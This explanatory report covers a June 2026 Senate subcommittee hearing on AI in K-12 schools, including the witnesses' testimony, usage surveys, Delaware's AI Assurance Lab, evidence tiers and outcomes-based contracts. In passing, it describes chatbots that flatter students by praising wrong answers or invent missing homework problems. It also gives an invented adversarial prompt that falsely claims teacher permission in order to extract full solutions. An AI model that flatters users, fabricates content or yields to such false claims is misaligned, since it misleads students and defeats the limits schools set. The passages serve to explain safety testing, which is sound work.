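# The June 2026 Senate hearing on AI in schools: guardrails, teacher training and human judgment

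## The hearing of June 16, 2026: who spoke and what they wanted

On June 16, 2026, a subcommittee of the US Senate's Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (HELP) Committee heard three witnesses on artificial intelligence in schools. The hearing, titled *The Future of K-12 Education in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, was held in Room 430 of the Dirksen Senate Office Building in Washington (Senate HELP Committee, 2026). K-12 means kindergarten through twelfth grade, roughly ages 5 to 18. Most of the discussion concerned generative AI, which produces text, images or other content on request, as chatbots such as ChatGPT do. Much of it was about guardrails. In this debate, a guardrail is any rule, test or technical limit meant to keep AI use in schools safe and useful for learning, such as a state law, a district's list of approved software or a filter inside a chatbot.

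The Subcommittee on Education and the American Family handles matters such as preschool programs, child care and family leave, according to the Senate HELP Committee. Tommy Tuberville, an Alabama Republican, chairs it, and Lisa Blunt Rochester of Delaware is the ranking member, its top Democrat. Two other Democrats, Tim Kaine of Virginia and Chris Murphy of Connecticut, also spoke. The witnesses were Cynthia Marten, Delaware's secretary of education; Erin Mote, who leads the nonprofit InnovateEDU and the EDSAFE AI Alliance; and Joshua Jones, chief executive of the Alabama company QuantHub. Marten and Jones came from the home states of the subcommittee's two leaders. No witness represented a company that builds AI models, a teachers' union or parents.

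### What a hearing can do, and who sets the rules

At a subcommittee hearing, senators question invited witnesses and put their written testimony on the public record, which Congress can then use when writing bills. WGMD's *Legislation Introduced to Integrate AI in Classrooms, Prepare American Students* quotes Blunt Rochester on a bill she had already written with the Republican senator Jon Husted to help states develop academic standards on AI. On June 4, Tuberville, Blunt Rochester and Kaine had also written to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs and policy questions for Congress, to ask for an investigation. By the day of the hearing, the GAO had agreed to study AI in K-12 education.

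The subcommittee cannot make a rule that binds schools. That would require Congress to pass a law or a federal agency to issue a regulation under authority granted by an existing law.

States and school districts make most decisions about classroom AI. Districts choose the software, states set standards and pass school laws, and federal law bars the US Department of Education from dictating what schools teach. The federal government has some influence through grants and privacy law. But Vilcarino (2026), in *At U.S. Senate Hearing, a Call for AI That Protects ‘Human Judgment’*, reported for the trade newspaper Education Week that there was no federal policy on guardrails for AI in schools when the senators met. At least seven states had enacted some policy. The legislative news service Legis1 cites a count of 68 bills on AI in classroom instruction across 27 states in 2026.

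Schools had meanwhile taken very different approaches to generative AI. In survey results the College Board, the nonprofit behind the SAT, published in October 2025, roughly two in five schools or districts did not allow students to use it at all. About one in five allowed it without a policy, 13% encouraged it in every class, and most of the rest left the decision to individual teachers or departments.

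The House of Representatives had already held hearings on AI in schools. In January 2026, its Education and Workforce Committee heard testimony on the lack of federal rules and guidance, as Vilcarino (2026) reported in *Fed Regulation of AI Is Virtually Nonexistent*. In February, a House subcommittee heard that teachers wanted federal direction. Sparks (2026), in *Teachers Want ‘Guardrails and Guidance’ on AI Use, Experts Tell Congress*, wrote that they relied instead on advice from states, professional bodies, technology companies and TikTok influencers. ACTE's *House Education and Workforce Committee Holds Hearing on AI in the Classroom* lists Mote among the witnesses at an earlier House hearing on the same subject.

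### The three witnesses

Marten has been a teacher, a principal, a superintendent and, under President Biden, deputy secretary of the US Department of Education. In *Written Testimony of Delaware Education Secretary Cynthia “Cindy” Marten*, she argued that AI is already in classrooms and that the open question is whether school systems will supply the guidance and safeguards to make it improve learning. She asked policymakers to treat AI literacy as a responsibility that schools share with families and communities, to give teachers ongoing training, and to govern AI through open processes, privacy protection and regular evaluation. Her written statement doesn't tie any of these requests to a federal program or a sum of money.

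Marten's department has a stake in the outcome. Its strategic plan aims to have at least 75% of Delaware's districts and charter schools using AI tools by June 2028, in full compliance with requirements on privacy, security and human review. It also created the AI Assurance Lab, a statewide program that reviews AI tools and publishes the findings. Marten therefore both promotes and supervises AI in schools, and the Delaware model that senators praised is her agency's work.

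Mote made the longest and most detailed case. In *Written testimony*, Mote (2026) told the senators that students and teachers had brought generative AI into schools themselves, rather than through the usual purchasing offices and pilot programs. She said many of the products they brought were consumer chatbots that companies had designed to please users and keep them coming back. Her central distinction was therefore between consumer products and tools that developers build for teaching. She argued that useful innovation requires safety and that safety does not slow it down.

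She asked Congress to restore the Education Department's Office of Educational Technology, pay for research into AI's effects on children, and fund teacher training through existing grants. She also asked it to protect funding for school internet and cybersecurity, support state trials of AI tools, and regulate risky products strictly and ordinary learning tools lightly.

Several of those requests are connected to Mote's own organizations. The EDSAFE AI Alliance is developing a benchmark with Arizona State University to measure how AI tools affect learning, and Mote proposed that state pilots use frameworks like it. InnovateEDU supports a network that campaigns for federally backed testing sites. The alliance also runs "policy labs" with states and districts, and one lab helped Delaware's education department publish a guide to media literacy and AI. Mote disclosed all of these ties in her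 testimony. Still, her praise for Delaware came from a partner, so the apparent agreement between two of the three witnesses was not fully independent.

Jones has the clearest commercial interest of the three. QuantHub builds AI and data literacy curriculum for schools, universities and employers, and has worked with Alabama's education department for four years. Jones presented AI in schools mainly as a question of preparing students for work. He reported that QuantHub had placed 100 high school and undergraduate students in paid data and AI internships, and that more than fifty employers now take part. He asked Congress to fund curriculum that developers can update continuously, give teacher training at least as much weight as content in federal workforce education grants, and expand paid work experience in AI and data fields from high school onward.

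QuantHub does work of all three kinds. Jones wrote that federal money should reward fast curriculum updates, and he cited his company's speed as evidence. He said AI agents draft the material and human experts check it, which cuts the work per module from roughly 200 hours to about six. He called this a twenty-fold improvement, but his figures make it about thirty-three-fold, and the six hours cover only "expert validation", so it is unclear exactly what he was comparing. His statement includes no evidence of how much students learned from the faster modules.

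### The senators' questions

Tuberville opened by saying that AI was coming to children's lives "whether you like it or not", and that the real issue was whether adults would help students use it well. According to his office's *Tuberville Leads HELP Subcommittee Hearing on AI in K-12 Education*, he asked how to protect students' privacy, make sure that AI gives accurate information, keep students from depending on it at the expense of critical thinking, and avoid leaving rural America behind. He also saw benefits, including lessons at a student's own pace and more time for teachers to teach.

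Blunt Rochester's opening had much in common with his. The Office of Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester's *Ranking Member Blunt Rochester Questions Experts on AI in K-12 Education* gives her statement in full. She spoke of a three-year-old granddaughter who will finish high school in 2039, and hoped the girl would understand that not every question has an instant answer. She said that the effects of AI on cognitive development were poorly understood and that guidelines for safe use varied from place to place. She wanted the witnesses to explain what Congress could do to help.

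Blunt Rochester disagreed most sharply with the administration over its transfer, announced the same day, of core Education Department functions to other agencies, including work on civil rights and on students with disabilities. She objected that Congress had not approved it. The dispute bears directly on the hearing because Mote was asking Congress to rebuild an office inside a department that the administration was taking apart.

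Murphy went further than either of them. He noted that teachers need a license before they enter a classroom and asked whether AI products for teachers should also have to pass an expert review first. The transcript in the Office of Senator Chris Murphy's *AI use in classrooms needs a lot more scrutiny* shows that neither Mote nor Marten quite answered. Mote talked about her benchmark and about states that test tools and share the evidence, while Marten talked about judging tools by whether students learn. Both were receptive to more scrutiny, but neither endorsed a compulsory approval process. Kaine spoke about the limits of the technology. He said AI would not recreate the relationship between a child and a teacher, according to News Radio KOTA's *Lawmakers wrestle over whether AI can make the grade in America’s classrooms* (2026).

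### How many students and teachers use AI

Blunt Rochester, citing unnamed "reports", told the hearing that 84% of high school students use generative AI for schoolwork and that 85% of teachers use AI in their work. Mote wrote that approximately 85% of teachers and 86% of students use generative AI "in their schoolwork". These figures come from two surveys with quite different questions, so their similarity doesn't mean that several researchers have confirmed the same fact.

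The 84% matches a College Board result. *U.S. High School Students' Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Adair, Howell and colleagues, 2025) asked about 600 students in grades 9 to 12 in May 2025 how often they used generative AI tools for schoolwork. Its 84% includes everyone who answered "often", "sometimes" or "rarely", so a student who had tried ChatGPT on one essay would count the same as one who used it every night. Across four rounds of the survey in early 2025, between 52% and 61% of students chose "often" or "sometimes", which is closer to what most people mean by "use".

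College Board's *Majority of High School Students Use Generative AI for Schoolwork* (2025) leads with a rise in the share of high school students using generative AI for schoolwork, from 79% in January to 84% in May. With samples of about 600, a five-point change is only slightly larger than chance alone could plausibly produce. The College Board also did not weight the answers to match the national student population, though it describes its samples as broadly representative.

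Mote took her numbers from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights nonprofit in Washington, and made a larger error with them. *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025) found that 86% of students had used AI for some purpose, 73% for personal reasons and 50% for school. Mote gave 86% as the share who had used it for schoolwork, which overstated the survey's result by 36 percentage points.

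The 85% figure for teachers is also broader than it sounds. Laird and her co-authors gave teachers a list of ways to use AI and counted anyone who had used it in class in at least one of those ways during the 2024-25 school year. Developing curriculum and content was the most common use, at 69%. The list also included adaptive testing and remote supervision of exams, which need not involve generative AI, so Mote went beyond the survey when he called it "generative." About a third of teachers reported two uses or fewer. Nearly a quarter said AI had been added to a product they already had.

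The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Use of AI in K-12 Schools Connected to Negative Effects on Students* draws on surveys of 806 public school teachers of grades 6 to 12 and 1,030 students in grades 9 to 12. The surveys also leave out elementary school, which is half of K-12.

The 84% and 50% figures both estimate nearly the same thing, the share of high school students who use AI for schoolwork. Adair and colleagues warn that a question's wording can change survey results a great deal when a technology is new, and that seems to have happened here. It is safest to say that at least half of American high school students, and possibly more than four in five, had used AI for schoolwork by mid-2025, many of them only occasionally. The pattern looks different for AI tools that schools adopt themselves. When Delaware surveyed its districts and charter schools about these tools, adults accounted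 for around 70% of the reported uses.

### How the press reported it

Two newspapers described the witnesses' requests in ways that could seem opposite. Vilcarino's report in Education Week opened with a call for state and district leaders to press for guardrails, and for better teacher training because the technology moves so fast. The Washington Times (2026) reported the next day that the witnesses had urged senators to "ease the federal regulatory burden" on AI in schools.

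The written testimony gives little support to the second version. Marten called for "strong guardrails" and did not ask for fewer federal rules. Jones made three requests about funding and did not discuss regulation. Only Mote wrote anything resembling the newspaper's claim. She warned that heavy, uniform mandates would hurt poor and rural districts that lack lawyers and technical staff, and she wanted light requirements for tools such as a reading aid for dyslexic students. But she also wanted strict controls on consumer chatbots and on products that simulate human relationships. No federal policy on classroom guardrails was in force, so there was little burden to ease. Mote was describing how Congress should design new rules, and her plan would, on balance, increase regulation.

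None of the remarks quoted in The Washington Times calls for deregulation, though a witness may have argued for looser rules in remarks it did not quote. The same article reports that Mote wants to bring back a federal technology office. The Washington Times also described the session as a first step toward "federal rulemaking", which agencies carry out.

Education Week came closer but had some inaccuracies. Its opening sentence put the responsibility on states and districts, whereas Mote addressed her list to Congress, and Jones's statement does not mention guardrails. The trade publication K-12 Dive organized its account around three federal requests: money for teacher training, research on AI's effects, and protection for internet and cybersecurity funding. That account is the best guide to what the witnesses wanted from Congress, although most of the requests were Mote's. *Senate hearing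 marks a shift in the K-12 AI debate*, by the consulting firm Whiteboard Advisors, gave more weight than the others to the fact that hardly anyone argued about whether schools should use AI, only about which tools belong there.

Several accounts also got smaller facts wrong. Legis1 (2026) attributed Blunt Rochester's 84% and 85% figures to Microsoft and the Pew Research Center, neither of which she named. The Center Square's *Educators seek balance between AI innovation, traditional learning* applied the 84% to all students instead of high school students and called the senator "Lisa Blunt". ACTE (2026), a trade association for career and technical education, called Jones "Joshua James". Education Week described InnovateEDU, a nonprofit, as a company. That error matters a little more than the others because Jones was the only witness who runs a business selling to schools.

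## Testing AI tools before students use them

Hardly anyone at the hearing disputed that schools will use AI, so schools need a way to tell good tools from bad ones. Gaines (2026), in *Welcome to the 'Wild West' of AI in schools*, reported for NPR in September that there was very little research on how AI can help students, even as districts pressed ahead with experiments. Digital Promise's *Evaluating AI in Education* (2026) covers guidance from 32 states and Puerto Rico and places most of them in the earliest of three stages, "Nascent and Exploratory".

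Delaware Governor Matt Meyer announced the state's AI Assurance Lab on January 10, 2026, at a summit in Dover, and said it would be the first effort of its kind in the country, according to Cape Gazette's *Meyer unveils plan to help schools tap artificial intelligence* (2026). In June, Marten told the senators that the state had launched it. Whether it is the first depends on what kind of vetting counts. Georgia already points its schools to a catalog of vetted software, but the vetting covers only security and data privacy, according to The Learning Agency's *What States Get Wrong In Their AI Education Guidance* (2026). Delaware also tests how a tool behaves.

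### How Delaware reviews a tool

The state began with the AI Tool Scan, the survey in which adults accounted for about 70% of reported uses. Marten testified that schools used AI mostly for planning, productivity and day-to-day operations. The 70% is a share of "use cases", not of people or hours, so a tool that a thousand students open every night may count no more than a scheduling aid in one office. Schools also can't report what they don't know about, such as a student's private chatbot account.

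Two other results of the scan probably matter more. Some school systems could not see whether or how AI products processed their students' data. Schools also often used products differently from how the vendor described them, so a reviewer who tests the advertised use may miss the actual one.

An invented example shows what each step of a review could catch. Suppose a company sells a tutor for middle school algebra homework, built on a larger firm's general-purpose chatbot. The company promises that the tutor gives hints but never gives answers. One district uses it with fourth graders.

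For half of the lab's review, reviewers read the vendor's documents on privacy, security, accessibility, equity, the design of the AI system and its intended use. For the tutor, they might learn that students' messages go to the larger firm, that neither company states how long it keeps them (a question for privacy law as well), and that screen-reading software for blind students can't read the equations. They could also learn that the manual covers grades 6 to 8, which should concern the district with the fourth graders. But this step depends on what the vendor has written down or conspicuously left out, so a false privacy statement would probably go unnoticed.

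In the other half, trained reviewers try the tool themselves. They include teachers, administrators and staff from the state's education and technology departments. They give the tool structured prompts prepared for the test. Marten described three kinds: realistic classroom situations, situations with missing information, and adversarial prompts that probe the tool's safety limits.

A realistic prompt for the tutor might include a student's wrong answer, such as x = 9 for 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5. The right answer is 17, and the student forgot to multiply the 4 by 3. A good tutor would send the student back to the first step, while an overly agreeable one might praise the answer. To test for missing information, the reviewer might type "I don't get number 7" without the problem, to see whether the tutor asks for it or makes one up. An adversarial prompt might claim that the teacher has allowed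 full solutions tonight. If the tutor then writes out the whole answer, the reviewer has little reason to trust the company's promise about hints.

The reviewers document every output and score it on a common rubric, a scoring guide with the same criteria for everyone. Each score needs written evidence. Someone who marks the tutor down for giving away answers must therefore point to the reply where it did so, and a colleague or the vendor can check. The rubric follows the four priorities of Delaware's 2024 guidance on generative AI: protecting student data, ethical use, equity, and better teaching and learning. It also draws on outside frameworks, including these:

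- The AI Risk Management Framework is a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, to how organizations should govern, map, measure and manage the risks of AI.
- HELM, short for Holistic Evaluation of Language Models, is a Stanford University project that runs many models through the same tasks and scores them on accuracy and on qualities such as fairness and toxicity.
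- AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, is a large set of hazardous prompts, on subjects such as violent crime and self-harm, for grading how often a chatbot responds unsafely.

None of the three can show whether a thirteen-year-old learns algebra. Marten also listed guidance from the association of state educational technology directors and child-safety benchmarks she did not name. She didn't explain which parts of each the lab uses or how much weight it gives them.

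Before the lab finalizes its findings, the vendor can respond, clarify and add evidence. The tutor's company might show that reviewers had mistakenly opened the teacher's version, which gives full solutions on purpose, and this would keep the lab from publishing an error. The company might also make the tutor refuse that one adversarial prompt without fixing the underlying weakness, so reviewers would need to try new wording before raising the score. Finally, the lab publishes its findings, which should give every district and charter school the same evidence for their decisions.

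### What Delaware has made public

Delaware has given far more detail about how the lab reviews tools than about the reviews it has done. Marten did not tell the senators how many tools the lab had reviewed, what its budget was or who directed it, and gave no example of a finding. As of early December 2026, neither a published review nor a web page for the lab was easy to find, though districts may have received reviews directly. The lab is part of the state education department. In January the state had not yet decided who would be in the lab, but Cape Gazette reported that its members would probably include superintendents, curriculum planners, teachers, school technology staff and students. Marten's June description of the reviewers did not include students.

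Accounts of what the lab tests also differ. According to K-12 Dive, Marten told the hearing that the lab checks whether tools fit teaching standards and produce "actual student outcomes". Education Week (2026) reported that teachers give their views on whether a product is safe and how much it improves learning, and quoted Marten as wanting teachers to try the tools with students. K-12 Dive also reported her saying in a webinar that the lab gathers data from teachers as they try tools. Her written testimony is the fullest account of the process, but it mentions no classroom trial or measure of learning.

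These accounts could all be accurate if the lab does classroom work that she left out of the written version. But a teacher's impression that a tool helps is much weaker evidence than a comparison of students who used it with similar students who didn't. Until Delaware publishes a review, outsiders can't tell which kind of evidence the lab collects.

### Trials, benchmarks and approval

Mote described Utah's Educational Technology Regulatory Sandbox as a supervised, time-limited trial that requires evidence from real classrooms before any tool can expand statewide. The term "sandbox" comes from financial regulation, where it refers to letting a company try a new product on a limited group of customers while the regulator watches.

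In a trial of this kind, ten algebra classes might use the invented tutor for a semester while ten similar classes did not. Comparing their test results could show that students who used the tutor learned no more algebra than the others. Delaware's prompts would miss that failure if the tutor was polite, accurate and safe. The drawback of a trial is that some students have to use the tool before anyone knows whether it works. AI products can also change a lot in a semester.

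Mote is the only source here for how Utah's program works, and she did not say how many tools had entered it or what happened to them. Her footnote to the passage cites a Brookings Institution report rather than a Utah document.

She also promoted the Learning Sciences Benchmark, a project of her alliance and Arizona State University that was still unfinished in June. A benchmark is a standard set of tests that lets buyers compare products. Mote wrote that this one would measure how a tool directly affects human cognition and student agency, whereas ordinary industry benchmarks measure speed or technical accuracy. At the hearing she said it would cover consumer-grade AI tools. That would fill a gap, because those tools reach classrooms without going through a purchasing office.

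It is unclear how the benchmark could do what Mote promised. Testers can easily check whether a tool's replies look like good teaching, such as whether the algebra tutor offers a hint before an answer. Measuring the effect on cognition requires students, time and a comparison group. She did not say which approach the benchmark takes. If it scores only replies, the result is a prediction about learning that can be only as accurate as the theory behind it. Developers could also tune their products to score well on a test they know in advance.

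Senator Chris Murphy wanted something stronger. According to his office's transcript, he began with the damage he believes AI has already done to children, then asked how to keep teachers from being "sucked in" by products whose makers profit from heavier use. Mote replied that the risk is different for young people because their brains are still developing, and said her own cutoff would be "rental car rules, 25 and over". She added that teachers need training too. Murphy answered that it might be "a little naive" to think adults are immune.

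He then proposed that experts approve products before they reached teachers. The experts would check that a product's real function was to supplement teachers' instruction, not to drive up their usage and the company's income. Besides her benchmark, Mote pointed to the "sandboxes" that she said Delaware, Utah and "even Vermont" were creating. Her written testimony describes Vermont's AI guidance and one district's teacher workshops, but no state testing program there.

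Murphy then turned to Marten, who said he was asking to interrupt "an algorithmic cycle". She said an individual can do that by noticing the cycle and stopping, but he wanted it done for whole school systems. Her own test was whether students had learned. Murphy closed by warning that a company focused on its investors might steer teachers toward its other products. Neither witness addressed who would approve products or whether one that failed should be kept out of schools.

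If Delaware's scan is representative, Murphy's idea would cover a large part of what schools do with AI, because most of the uses the scan found were by adults. Mandatory approval would require a company to satisfy the experts before it could sell to anyone, whereas a Delaware district could buy the hypothetical tutor the day after a damning review. That is a much stronger protection, but the approving body's mistakes would also matter more, because no school could buy a wrongly rejected tool. The cost and delay would affect small companies most.

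The senator did not specify a state or federal body, a standard of proof, or a rule for products that change after approval. His test would also be hard to apply because reviewers can't determine a company's motives from a tool's replies. They could look for signs such as constant reminders to return, offers to upgrade, or fees that rise with use. A short trial would miss some of these, so approval might need records from several months of ordinary use.

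A voluntary program similar to Murphy's idea already exists. Digital Promise's *A New Certification to Empower Informed AI Product Procurement* describes a process in which a company applies, submits evidence and receives a digital badge if the nonprofit's experts find that its product meets the requirements for "Responsibly Designed AI". But the companies that worry Murphy most have the least reason to apply. If a product has no badge, a school can't tell whether the product failed the review or the company never applied.

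### The limits of a passing grade

Delaware's findings don't bind anyone, which Marten says is deliberate. She said the lab exists to build shared evidence and the capacity to use it, and testified that it should not replace local authority and is "not a compliance exercise". Government Technology reported that she sees the state as building a "superhighway" rather than acting as a gatekeeper, with the lab sparing 19 school districts from evaluating tools on their own.

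There is a good case for this, since a small district might never discover by itself where the algebra tutor sends its students' messages, and one careful review is cheaper than 19 hurried ones. A vendor that expects every district in the state to read a bad review also has a reason to fix the problem. But that pressure depends on publication, the part of the process that has produced the least so far. Voluntary findings may also fail to address the problem Marten raised in January, when she said that inconsistent use of AI "becomes inequity", because districts without a strong technology staff may not open the report, while those with one will read it and bargain with the vendor.

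Even a careful review covers only a small sample of what students will type. If reviewers send the tutor 100 prompts drawn at random from students' messages and get no unsafe replies, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a thousand students sending ten messages each a day would receive about 300 unsafe replies daily. Adversarial prompts are harder than ordinary homework questions, so the real number should be lower, but a short test with no failures can't rule out a fault that thousands of students would soon encounter. Marten did not disclose how many prompts the lab uses or whether reviewers repeat them, which matters because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time.

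An AI product can change after testing. The Delaware Department of Education tells schools that many AI platforms are interfaces to another company's system, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, and that they should expect rapid change. The invented tutor could pass in March and behave differently in September because the company behind its underlying system had updated the model, even if the tutor's maker had changed nothing. Apfel reports in *Study: EdTech Is Rushing AI Integration Before Proving It Works* that Courtney Allison of EdReports, a nonprofit that reviews teaching materials, said such behind-the-scenes updates make it hard for schools to ensure that products work.

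In the webinar, Marten called for a repeating cycle of testing and correction, but her testimony includes no schedule for retesting and no requirement that vendors report changes. If a review named the version tested and had an expiry date, districts would at least know when to stop relying on it.

A tool can pass every safety prompt without teaching students anything. At the January summit, Meyer said the standard for adopting a tool was whether it improves outcomes and makes learning stronger, safer and fairer, according to *Education in the First State*, the education department's newsletter. Structured prompts can test safety and some aspects of fairness, but they can't establish that a tool improves learning.

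EdReports found that only one of ten vendors had third-party evidence that its AI features improved educational outcomes, as Apfel reported in September. Mote would require companies to meet one of the ESSA evidence tiers, the federal levels of proof for school programs, before selling to schools. Soon after the lab's announcement, Delaware resident Michelle Parsons wrote in a letter to the Cape Gazette, *AI must be governed wisely* (2026), that guardrails "manage risk, not results". She asked for enforceable standards for revising or dropping tools that do not improve outcomes.

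The department that judges AI tools also wants at least 75% of districts and charter schools to use them by June 2028. Because the target counts whole districts and schools, a district where a few teachers plan lessons with a chatbot might count the same as one that gives every student an AI tutor. Marten gave no starting figure, but the scan found AI already in use across Delaware's schools, so the state may be closer to the target than the 75% figure suggests.

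The goal requires full compliance, including keeping a "human in the loop" (a person who checks an AI system's output before it takes effect). That requirement should discourage careless adoption. But if the lab is not a compliance exercise, someone else has to check compliance, and Marten did not say who.

The state has other ties to the industry. Vendors demonstrated their products at the summit where Meyer announced the lab. Delaware News' *Delaware First State in the Nation to Partner with OpenAI* reports that the state is also a founding partner in OpenAI's program to train and certify people in AI skills. The lab may well have to judge school products that run on OpenAI's models. There is no evidence that these ties have made any review more lenient. Still, every harsh finding makes the 75% target a little harder to reach, and outsiders can't check for leniency without reviews to read.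 A published review that advised schools against a popular tool would do much to settle the doubt.

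## Which products schools should buy, and how strictly to regulate each kind

A review like Delaware's covers one product at a time. Mote wanted schools to first separate products into two broad categories: consumer tools, made for the general public, and purpose-built tools, designed for teaching and supplied under a contract with a school or district.

### Consumer tools and purpose-built tools

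Mote argued that a consumer chatbot built for user satisfaction and retention becomes sycophantic, tending to agree with whoever is typing. She thinks this is bad for teaching for two reasons. A student who has misunderstood something needs to find out, but an agreeable chatbot may confirm the mistake. She also thinks stuck students need a period of "productive struggle" with a problem, which a chatbot prevents if it supplies the answer.

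She describes a purpose-built tool as one that sets tasks slightly beyond what the student can do alone and gives only enough help for the next step. Her example is math software in Alabama that adjusts the difficulty of word problems to each student's performance and shows teachers which early algebra skills students lack.

These descriptions reflect what developers aim for, and products don't always behave as intended. A math program can praise a wrong answer. A consumer chatbot can give hints if asked, though a student who wants to finish quickly probably won't ask for them. Mote cited no study comparing purpose-built tools with consumer chatbots among similar students.

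She also weakened the distinction herself by testifying that the "vast majority" of software sold as educational technology is consumer technology repackaged with an educational layer.

Such a layer can still be useful. The developer can instruct the underlying model to withhold answers. The developer can also filter certain subjects, show teachers the conversations and sign a contract that limits what happens to student data. But the model may still tend to please users, and a persistent student may get past the instructions. The invented algebra tutor from Delaware's review would be purpose-built according to its contract but could still sometimes act like a consumer chatbot.

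The companies don't divide neatly by type of product either. Mote supported her case for combining AI with human tutors by citing a trial in British classrooms by Google's LearnLM team, but Google also offers the Gemini chatbot to the public. ClassLink's *Despite Push to Pare Back Ed Tech, Report Finds Districts’ Inventories Are Still Growing* reports that ChatGPT, a consumer tool by her definition, has entered a list of the 40 educational technology products that American schools use most. A product's label is therefore a weak guide to how it teaches, though a better guide to its contract, which matters for privacy.

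### Five quality indicators

Mote wants districts and states to look beyond a label and base their buying on five quality indicators, which Education Week (2024) summarized when the groups behind them announced the effort. Under these indicators, a product should be safe, which means it protects personal data, and interoperable, which means it connects easily with a school's other technology. It should also be usable for both teachers and students, inclusive, which covers accessibility for a broad range of students, and grounded in sound research.

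Mote called the coalition behind the indicators "student, family, and educator-centric", which senators could have taken to mean that parents and students wrote them. 1EdTech, a member, describes the coalition as "seven leading edtech organizations", one of which is Mote's InnovateEDU. The indicators may well be sensible, since the members include professional associations and nonprofits with long experience of school technology.

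Districts apply the five unevenly. CoSN's *U.S. State of EdTech 2026* (2026) found that 56% of surveyed districts required vendors to supply information about safety, and fewer asked about each of the other four. CoSN, an association of school technology leaders, belongs to the coalition.

Mote testified that Ohio is building a repository of educational technology that will show districts what is known about each product's privacy, interoperability and evidence. It will draw on the EdTech Index, a product directory run by ISTE, another coalition member. The repository would spare small districts from asking every vendor the same questions. But its usefulness will depend on the quality of the certificates and studies that go into it, and Mote set a low minimum for the evidence indicator.

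### What the ESSA tiers require

She wants every product to meet at least Tier 4 of the Every Student Succeeds Act (ESSA), the main federal law on K-12 schooling, as the "non-negotiable ticket" into classrooms. The North Carolina Department of Public Instruction lists the law's four tiers, from strongest to weakest:

- Tier 1, strong evidence, requires at least one well-designed and well-run experiment. Normally that means chance decides which students get the program.
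- Tier 2, moderate evidence, requires a good quasi-experiment, which compares similar groups without assigning students at random.
- Tier 3, promising evidence, requires a correlational study that uses statistics to correct for differences between students who used the program and students who didn't.
- Tier 4, a demonstrated rationale, requires a reasoned account of why the program should work and a plan to study whether it does.

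Studies for the top three tiers must find a statistically significant positive effect, according to the Kentucky Department of Education. Studies for Tiers 1 and 2 must also include at least 350 participants in more than one school or district. Tier 4 has neither requirement. According to *Tier 4*, the U.S. Department of Education's guide to educational technology, a product in that tier needs a logic model (a step-by-step account of how it should lead to the result), earlier research with positive findings, and efforts by an education agency or outside evaluator to find out if it works.

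The company behind the algebra tutor could do this in a few weeks, even if no student had learned anything from the tutor. It would draw a chart in which hints lead to more practice and practice leads to better algebra, cite published research on hints, and arrange for a university to begin a study. A vendor can even write the logic model itself, as the software company Instructure did for its product Mastery Connect, according to Instructure's *Resource Center*.

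Tier 4 evidence is also already enough for most federal school money. According to the California Department of Education, federal school-improvement funds require Tiers 1 to 3, but other programs under Titles I to IV of the law can rely on any of the four. Mote's rule would mainly extend Tier 4, the weakest existing standard, to products that schools buy with other money.

That would do some good, because a vendor would have to say what its product is for and let someone examine it. But it looks like weak protection against consumer chatbots, because the largest AI companies can afford a logic model and a study more easily than a small educational publisher can.

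A higher tier isn't a guarantee either. A 2021 opinion essay in Education Week questioned whether one positive study should make a program "evidence-based" when several others found no benefit. The essay reported that 70% of Title I spending over three years at one district's central office and four of its schools went to programs and practices with just one supporting study.

### Where the 40% and the 2,982 come from

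Mote told senators that about 40% of purpose-built tools meet an ESSA tier, but only 2% of consumer tools do. Her nonprofit produced those figures with Instructure, which makes the classroom platform Canvas. According to Instructure (2026), the partners used browser data from August to December 2025 to identify 150 of the most-used classroom technologies, then checked whether recognized outside reviewers had matched any public studies of them to a tier.

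Only about half of the products in Mote's 40% had a study that found a benefit. Government Technology's *Study Finds Most Common Ed-Tech Tools Not Backed by Evidence* reports that 2% of purpose-built tools reached Tier 1, 5% Tier 2, 14% Tier 3 and 19% Tier 4. The tools in the first three tiers, 21% of the total, had such a study, while those in Tier 4 had only a rationale and a plan.

The 2% is hard to interpret. Instructure's announcement doesn't say how many of the 150 tools were in each group. If 50 were consumer tools, 2% would be a single product. Companies that sell to the general public also have little reason to commission a study to satisfy an American education law, so the lack of a study doesn't show that a tool fails to teach. And if most educational software is repackaged consumer technology, some of the products that Instructure counted as purpose-built may belong with the consumer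 tools.

Her other figure, an average of 2,982 tools per district in a year, comes from Instructure's *The EdTech Top 40*, which covers September 2024 to May 2025 and more than 3.7 million students. A browser extension recorded which products people opened, so a free website that one teacher visited once may count as much as a reading program the district bought for every school. Large districts will also tend to have higher counts because they have more users.

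Mote treated the 2,982 tools as a sign of chaotic purchasing, and some of that number surely is. But a purchasing rule cannot control products that nobody purchased, such as the chatbots that students and teachers brought in themselves. The figures for individuals are much lower, at 48 tools per student and 50 per teacher over the year. eSchool News (2025) reports that the teacher figure had risen by one.

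### Paying vendors for results

To keep schools from buying products on marketing promises, Mote recommends outcomes-based contracts, which tie part of the vendor's pay to measured student results. A new Michigan law requires schools to use such a contract to get money from a $50 million fund for online tutoring, according to education reporter Jill Barshay's FutureEd column *What Happens When Tutoring and EdTech Vendors’ Pay Depends on Student Results?*

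In an invented example, a district signs up 400 students for the algebra tutor. It pays the company a fixed fee of $60,000, plus $100 for each student whose score on the district's math test rises by at least 10 points between fall and spring. The company can earn at most $100,000, 40% of which depends on results. It receives $90,000 if 300 students reach the target and $72,000 if only 120 do.

The payment then depends on how the contract defines success. Suppose that only 180 of the same students in the strong year would have met an equivalent target on the state test, perhaps because the district's test resembles the tutor's exercises. If the contract used the state test, the company would lose $12,000 even though the students had learned just as much.

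A comparison group changes the payment even more, because students usually improve over a school year with or without a tutor. If 60% of similar students who never used the tutor also gained 10 points, the district should have expected 240 of its 400 students to do so anyway. That leaves 60 students whose gains can be attributed to the tutor, so at $100 each the company would earn $6,000 instead of $30,000.

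| Measure of success | Students counted | Contingent pay | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| District test, strong year | 300 | $30,000 | $90,000 |
| District test, weak year | 120 | $12,000 | $72,000 |
| State test, strong year | 180 | $18,000 | $78,000 |
| District test, strong year, above comparison group | 60 | $6,000 | $66,000 |

A company would reasonably demand a higher price per student before accepting the last version. But under the simple count, schools can pay for growth that would have happened anyway. Under an earlier outcomes-based contract for math tutoring in Duval County, Florida, the share of students proficient in math rose from 28% to 46%, but FutureEd points out that nobody knows how similar students without tutoring did.

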